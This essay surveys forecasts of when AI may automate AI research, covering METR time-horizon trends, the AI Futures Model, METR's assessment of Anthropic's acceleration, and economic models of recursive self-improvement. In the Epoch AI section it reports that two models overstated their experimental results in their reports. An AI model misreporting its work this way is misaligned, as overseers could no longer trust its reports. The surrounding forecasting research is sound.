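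*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take over all work within 20 years and wages collapse before the process is complete. Whatever workers lose, the owners of the machines gain, and total demand holds up as long as the owners spend or invest the money. The collapse in wages therefore need not mean that nobody could buy what the machines produce, which is another common objection. Consumer preferences are a more serious limit. If manufactured goods become almost free, people may spend most of their income on things they want from other people, such as nursing or live music. Those services would then make up most of the economy, and their slow improvement would hold down its measured growth. This is the weak-link argument applied to consumption instead of production.

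### What recent growth can show

Current forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than 200. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. It also converts an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu to an extra 0.12% of growth a year for ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that generative AI can affect by the savings on each task. His method covers cheaper ways of doing existing work, so it leaves out the feedback from output to research that would cause explosive growth.

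The 3% growth of 2025 is consistent with almost all of these forecasts. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses Jones's work to argue that AI could advance rapidly and still have a fairly small effect on total growth for many years. Ordinary growth is therefore weak evidence against powerful AI, as it would be under Hanson's modes. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies a hyperbolic growth model to feedback within AI research. It adds randomness to the model and derives limits on how early an observer could distinguish such an acceleration from steady exponential growth.

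Some people expect no warning in growth figures. Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has said that in his main scenario "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". Aschenbrenner's forecast is much easier to check, because 30% growth in 2030 would require the world economy's growth rate to rise tenfold from its 2025 level.

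## Dates worked out from measured AI progress

Superhuman AI may arrive without first showing up in economic statistics, so many forecasters now measure the AI systems themselves. They test each new model, fit a trend to the results, choose the level that would count as superhuman, and extend the trend to the date when it reaches that level. The forecasts with the earliest dates mostly come from this method. It relies on recent data instead of guesses about the brain or the distant past, but it works only if the tests measure the abilities that matter and the trend continues.

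### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used trend comes from METR, the organisation where Cotra works. METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and hires professionals with about five years' experience to do the same tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeeded. It runs each AI six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's 50% time horizon.

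If a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is four hours. METR's curve is fitted on a scale where each doubling of task length is an equal step, and four hours is two doublings from both one hour and 16 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, not how long an AI can work alone, as is often assumed. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who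 already knew the code would be faster.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, so horizons doubled 4.75 times in 20 months, or once every 4.2 months, although METR changed the tasks in between.

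METR needed harder tasks because the models had become nearly too capable for the old ones to measure. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January contained 228 tasks, of which only 31 took a person eight hours or more. The 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra in March had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence. At the current pace, models would take about 13 months to progress from the lower limit to the upper one.

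*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the older data, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would move a forecast by only about four months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would also distort the doubling time.

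*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models could pass through that range quickly without improving much. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily each time task length doubles. The fast growth in time horizons since early 2025 has been in this steadier range, so it is better evidence of real improvement than the growth just before it.

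### Extending the line to a year of work

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes

log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings

and at 3.6 months each they take about 22 months. The line therefore reaches a one-year horizon in about October 2028. The table shows how the date changes with the doubling time and the horizon that a forecaster requires. Seven months is roughly the average doubling time from 2019 to 2025.

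| Required 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 | July 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 | February 2033 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | May 2030 | August 2033 | June 2038 |

Raising the required task length from a month to a whole career, a factor of 480, delays the date by less than three years at the current pace. People who disagree about the required length can therefore roughly agree on the date, as long as they expect the trend to last. If the doubling time is twice as long, the wait is also twice as long, whatever task length is required.

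It is hard to decide whether any of these horizons amounts to superhuman AI. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, while most jobs involve other people and success in them is harder to define. METR has found similar trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several powers of ten, so an AI could have a one-year horizon on software and a one-day horizon on something else.

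### The AI Futures Model

A straight extrapolation doesn't account for changes in the pace of progress. As with Cotra's model, shortages of money, chips or electricity could slow the trend, and AI that does more of the research could speed it up. The trend may also steepen because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would pass one working year in spring 2028 and become infinite in late 2029.

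AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines these influences. The group runs the model many times with different values for each uncertain quantity. Data supply some of the values, and the authors' intuition supplies the rest. The model has five main thresholds:

- **Automated coder:** a leading AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** AI can do all of the company's AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's.
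- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** AI exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** AI exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

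The original version used METR's trend to estimate how much effective computation an automated coder needs. Once coding is automated, a company can set up experiments much faster, but it still has limited computers to run them on. Progress then depends most on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from the results. The model estimates how quickly AI's taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. Its later thresholds, about cognitive work in general, are much rougher because they require translating ability in AI research into ability at everything else.

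Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the model's dates with their own judgment. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for a shortage of data and for mistakes he had not found. Kokotajlo's intuition was that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model and moved his forecast later.

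### From December 2025 to August 2026

The dates then moved earlier twice in eight months. The medians below are for the automated coder. The medians of 2030 and 2035 the group published in January 2026 are later because they are for AGI.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Not given |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Not given |
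| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) changed both inputs that matter in a simple extrapolation. New models had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

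By August, the authors no longer wanted to depend on horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough. They preferred to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

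log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The required level is less of a mystery here, but the starting point is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey that AI made them about four times as fast. A METR study had found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

The group's other new method was to extrapolate the revenue of AI companies. At the end of 2025, the leading companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and revenue was growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, they would earn $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031, close to the output of the whole world economy. The group had earlier called this extrapolation somewhat silly, since every fast-growing technology industry before AI has levelled off. They were encouraged that horizons,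 uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder. But all three trends depend on recent improvements in models, so they would probably all fail together if models stopped improving.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision followed an eleven-week investigation by METR staff at Anthropic, which finished at the end of October 2026. They interviewed employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

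The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's older models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

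METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration AI had caused, since more computers or a lucky discovery could also speed a company up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

Readers cannot check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it warned that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

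*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redraws the public chart with a different fit. The points also fit one large jump when Anthropic moved to Mythos, a bigger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump of that kind happens once, so a forecaster should not extend it into the future, but even on this reading progress after the jump is well above the old pace.

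Cotra pointed out that for AI to double the overall pace of progress, it must raise researchers' productivity by much more than a factor of two. Suppose that extra training computation and better methods each used to contribute half of the progress, and that only the methods have sped up. The methods must then improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If their labour and those computers matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra raised this to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. The two figures are close, but Cotra's depends on simple assumptions about how labour and computers combine, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

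### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. They took the part of the speed-up that AI had caused to be 1.7. Dividing METR's doubling in the proportion it guessed gives nearly the same figure:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

METR's limits of 1.3 and 3 would become about 1.2 and 2.4. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure METR found when it included all developers, AI's part is only about 1.3.

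Their model had not expected this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The authors therefore tried several simpler extrapolations as well. These are their dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
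| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the authors settled on 2027 as the likely year, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In December 2025, Lifland had expected even the automated coder, a much lower threshold, to take until 2032.

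Most of the rows start from data about a single company, which makes their close agreement less reassuring. The earliest date comes from runs that the authors had considered very unlikely three months before. If the model was wrong in a way that none of its runs allowed for, the runs that happen to match the new figure may be a poor guide to what happens next. The authors looked for a mistake of this kind but reached no firm conclusion. They also said that they had written quickly and might have made errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main result. When they kept only runs that also matched a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model's dates moved later.

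Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was mainly surprised that so many experts were surprised. He noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shifted towards expecting early automation of AI research, because AI was better at it and improving faster than he had realised. He was less convinced that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A twofold speed-up with no extra growth in computing rules out the view that more research labour makes almost no difference, but a shortage of computers for experiments could still slow progress a little later.

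### Work that is harder to check

METR's horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest tasks for AI companies to train models on, because a program can automatically reward a correct proof or working code. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI abilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

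For its November update, METR tested some of that other work. It asked models to design new tests of AI, a normal part of METR's own job, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, the best new models' test designs were "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects it to remain difficult to establish a trend for such tasks. Forecasters therefore have no trend to extrapolate for the skill that, in the AI Futures Model, matters most after coding.

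In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested that skill directly by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

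This result is compatible with METR's estimate. A company can double its pace with AI that writes code, runs experiments and finds errors while people supply the ideas. But a superhuman AI researcher has to supply the ideas too, and these models were nowhere near doing so. The test's main limitation is that it involved only one method. Models are also improving quickly, so they may soon succeed where they failed in October.

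OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success in October ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Completing slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

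*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), makes the most detailed case against the short forecasts. Naam compared horizons at 80% success, where the gap is much larger. His reconstruction of METR's trend put the best model's horizon in September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his estimate for Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models in both settings, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

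The smaller ratios are fairer because the others compare one company's models with another's. If the time horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, closing the gap would take five doublings, and the predicted date would be only about 18 months later. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, and OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled over the longer period from March to October.

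An 80% horizon may also be a poor measure of everyday work. If a fifth of the tasks that employees give an agent are impossible or too vague to complete, the agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%. Naam considered this objection and another, that Anthropic might be far ahead of its rivals. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it is, because the company has not published comparable data. Naam called withholding the data irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

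Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

### The probability by 2070

In the group's August forecasts, Lifland gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by October 2070. Halstead gave the same chance by January 2050, and Kokotajlo by April 2030. In December 2025, Lifland's date for 90% was 2085. The group has not published a new figure for 2070 since METR's assessment, but a new one would presumably be higher.

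These probabilities are high because so much time remains before 2070. Even if horizons doubled only once every seven years, they would reach a working year by then. Alternatively, the present trend might last until the end of 2027, bringing the horizon to about 360 hours, and then slow to one doubling every five years. The horizon would then reach a working year in 2040 and a 40-year career in 2067. A shortage of chips, money or electricity could therefore make a forecast for 2028 wrong without much affecting one for 2070.

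A delay past 2070 would need a different kind of obstacle. Horizons on checkable tasks might keep growing while AI remained poor at choosing what to investigate, as a sceptic would expect from Epoch AI's test. Kokotajlo has been unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, but he named two that seemed plausible. Models may not be able to keep learning while they work, and they may need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing. If overcoming either limit requires an entirely new idea, we can't estimate when that idea will arrive by extending the present trend.

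Governments or companies could also halt AI development. The August forecasts assume that developers move as fast as is technically feasible. If there is a 10% chance that a ban prevents an automated coder until after 2070, Lifland's 90% becomes 81%. His November post calls for an industry-wide pause, which would slow development below the pace the forecasts assume, followed by an international agreement.

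An automated coder is also only the first threshold in the AI Futures Model. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of it. If superintelligence took longer, there would still be decades for it to arrive before 2070. Neither METR's tasks nor the model provides a trend for physical work, which high-level machine intelligence would also have to do.

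## Whether self-improving AI would cause a sudden break

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI could do all of a leading company's AI research. This would be a turning point for the world only if the AI then rapidly improved itself far beyond human ability. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that it would, but he gave no reason to expect each generation of machines to improve enough on the last. Philosophers have since tried to supply a reason, and economists have tried to measure how strong the self-improvement effect is.

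### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
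2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, that stop people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. He chose these periods to be cautious and thought the later steps might take only years. But his conclusion would be true even if superintelligence came several decades after human-level AI, so the argument as he stated it does not establish a sudden break.

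Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose had objected that human thought goes beyond anything an ordinary computer can do. Chalmers replied that Penrose still treats the brain as a physical mechanism, and that engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle had objected that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers answered that his argument depends only on behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

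The step from AI to AI+ depends on how engineers build the AI, because some methods of producing intelligence do not extend beyond the human level. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they cannot produce geniuses by getting better at it. Likewise, making a brain simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the brain it copies. Chalmers replied that engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer, and that even simulated brains could speed up the search for a better method. He also considered the objection that people may already be close to the highest possible intelligence, and answered that it would be surprising if evolution had reached the limit so recently. Today's most capable systems come from machine learning, one of the methods he considered extendible, so the premise that AI will lead to AI+ looks safer than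 it did in 2010.

Most of the dispute is about the last premise. Chalmers supported it with the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if a 10% gain makes only a 5% gain possible in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

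Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he argued that a 10% gain in intelligence would more likely lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. As evidence, he said that a fairly small advantage in ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. He added that much faster hardware could produce some of the same effects even if gains in intelligence were limited.

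He also admitted that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. But he showed that the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that people can use to build machines with more of the same ability, and a connection between that ability and others that matter. If programmers keep building better programmers, and better programmers tend to reason better about science, then scientific ability will rise with programming ability. A connection with programming is easier to believe for science than for wisdom or happiness.

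Chalmers thought the argument was most likely to fail, if it did, because people or machines would choose not to keep improving AI. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Vinge had made the same point about competition.

### The feedback loop as a formula

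Economists have replaced Chalmers's thesis about intelligence with a quantity that they can try to measure. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and that the number of computers stays fixed. Let S be the total amount of research done so far, and let r be the number of times the software's efficiency doubles whenever S doubles. Efficiency here means how much research a given computer can do, so it is proportional to Sʳ. Because the AI does all the research, the amount of new research each month is also proportional to Sʳ. Dividing by S gives the proportional growth rate:

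growth rate of S = constant × Sʳ ÷ S = constant × Sʳ⁻¹

If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as research accumulates, and growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Each doubling of S takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long when r is 1.2 and 1.15 times as long when r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes four months, all the doublings at r = 1.2 together take

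4 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 31 months

The table shows how long it takes to complete a given number of doublings.

| Doublings of total research | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 15 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 40 months | 7 years |
| 20 | 29 months | 7 years | 34 years |
| Infinitely many | 31 months | Never | Never |

Physical limits would stop the fastest case well before infinity. A computer has to perform at least some operations to produce an answer, so software cannot become infinitely efficient. The loop with an r of 1.2 would reach that ceiling after about 21 months if the best possible software were a thousand times as efficient as the software at the start, and after about 28 months if it were a million times as efficient. The height of the ceiling therefore affects the size of the explosion much more than its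 length.

The loop with an r of 0.8 would take about ten years to make software a thousand times as efficient. The same gain would take just over six years at the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured, but only if companies kept adding researchers and computers. When r is below 1, progress continues and superintelligence may still arrive, but automating research would produce only a burst of progress that gradually fades, unless something besides better software kept it going.

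### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of efficiency and concluded that it grows about 2.5-fold a year. He estimated that staff at leading AI laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms, the ratio is

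0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He compared this result with earlier ones:

- Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 in 2025.
- Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.
- Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.
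- Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 for computer chess in 2024.

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below it. Ho and Whitfill warned that the data on both research effort and its results are very imperfect. A headcount, for example, includes salespeople and leaves out the computers that researchers use for experiments. All the estimates also come from years when people did nearly all the research, and the return could change once machines do it.

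Tadepalli objects that the simple formula treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. For an explosion, AI has to become efficient at its own tasks fast enough, and the share left to people has to shrink fast enough. Each condition has its own version of r, which must be above 1.

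To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, he used METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. By his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research that people still have to do. The return for this condition is 3.45, far above 1, although its interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate assumes that METR's tasks are similar in length to real research tasks. They may not be, because METR chose them to test AI rather than to represent laboratory work.

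When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, 49% of the runs produced an explosion. He stressed that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. He was more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80% of runs. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. In this model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, but an explosion can still occur if that share shrinks fast enough.

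In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop can already sustain itself. They assumed an r of 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain in turn doubles research effort. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points, and Anthropic's staff reported becoming four times as productive. That is one doubling for every eight points, so the loop was too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues also thought the staff had probably overstated their productivity gain.

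They also thought that the loop was getting stronger. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff had reported a rise to a factor of about 12. That rise would meet the condition if the models gained fewer than about seven index points in the meantime, but such informal reports would be weak evidence that an explosion had started. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This does not show whether an explosion had started either, because the company was adding staff and computers during that period, and a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without such additions.

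Davidson and Houlden estimated that, if an explosion happened, there would be about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and only about a 20% chance of more than ten. So even two of the researchers who take the idea most seriously expect growth well short of the vertical line that the formula produces.

### Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop

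Suppose a laboratory has enough computers to test ten ideas a week. If AI gives it a thousand times as many ideas, it can still test only ten. The extra ideas help if the AI can choose the best ten or learn more from each test, but these gains may run out.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computers, but if it is below 1, a fixed number of computers limits research effort however much thinking the AI does. Whitfill and Wu (2025) showed in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that, in that second case, an explosion with a fixed number of computers would require progress to speed up even with an unchanging team of human researchers, which they found fairly implausible.

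Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. If total computing power is what matters, these choices imply an elasticity of about 2.6, which makes labour and computing good substitutes. But realistic tests of new ideas may need to get larger as the largest models do. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, the elasticity fell to about zero. In that case, more thinking would be almost useless without more experiments.

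The same data thus support either conclusion, depending on an assumption that they cannot confirm or rule out. There were only 27 observations, and the authors had to guess some of the most important figures. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. The exact fraction would not matter if it had stayed constant. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. This suggests that nobody outside the companies knows the fraction well enough to assume that it never changed.

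One possible way around the bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict how a method will perform in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. An AI that made such predictions better than people do would ease the bottleneck without new computers. More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. But it lets the company train a more powerful model with the same computers, and realistic experiments then have to match that model, which offsets some of the gain.

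Another difficulty, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that many improvements to AI software have helped mainly in very large training runs. If companies stopped adding computers, new methods of this kind might make little difference. But researchers may have found so many of them only because companies were building larger models and had a reason to look. With a fixed number of computers, they might look for methods that work at that scale. Training data could also be a bottleneck, though AI may be able to help produce more of it.

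They expect progress in "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, the total computing power needed can fall only by half. Some improvements are also limited from the start. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. A loop could therefore run with an r above 1 for a while and then slow down.

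Even a brief acceleration could bring a large change. Suppose that r is 1.2 for the first five doublings of research and then drops to 0.8. The first five take 15 months and the next five another 15, by which time software is about a thousand times as efficient. By then, the growth rate is back where it began instead of rising without limit, but people would have had less than three years to adapt.

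Altman described a loop in which profits from AI pay for more computers. That loop would ease the bottleneck, but more slowly, because someone has to build the chips, power supplies and data centres. People can also obstruct it more easily. According to the same paper, local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

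The most systematic philosophical attack on the idea came from David Thorstad, who had also criticised the judging of Open Philanthropy's essay contest. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, was willing to assume that machines could become about as intelligent as people. He objected to the claim that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeded the human level by several orders of magnitude. He gave five reasons for doubt:

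- An extraordinary claim about growth requires extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones.
- A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process.
- Growth eventually runs into physical limits and shortages of resources.
- Exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad's evidence that good ideas become harder to find comes from several industries. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years only because companies put far more money and people into the work. Thorstad argued that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because it comes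 from the subject rather than from whoever studies it.

He is right that ideas get harder to find, but r already includes this effect. An explosion can happen even as research becomes less productive, as long as each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs. By this measure, his semiconductor example supports the opposite conclusion. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That is a return of around 5, far above the threshold of 1. There was no explosion in semiconductors because chips did not do the research on chips. Returns can also be very low, as in the drug industry, so the result depends on which industry AI software resembles.

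Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies the weak-link argument to algorithms. If a tenth of the work cannot go faster, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli partly answers this with a model that includes such bottlenecks and lets AI gradually remove them. If the part that cannot speed up shrinks from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit rises from ten times to 100 times. But this answer covers only research tasks that AI can learn to do, and not a shortage of experiments, which the model leaves out.

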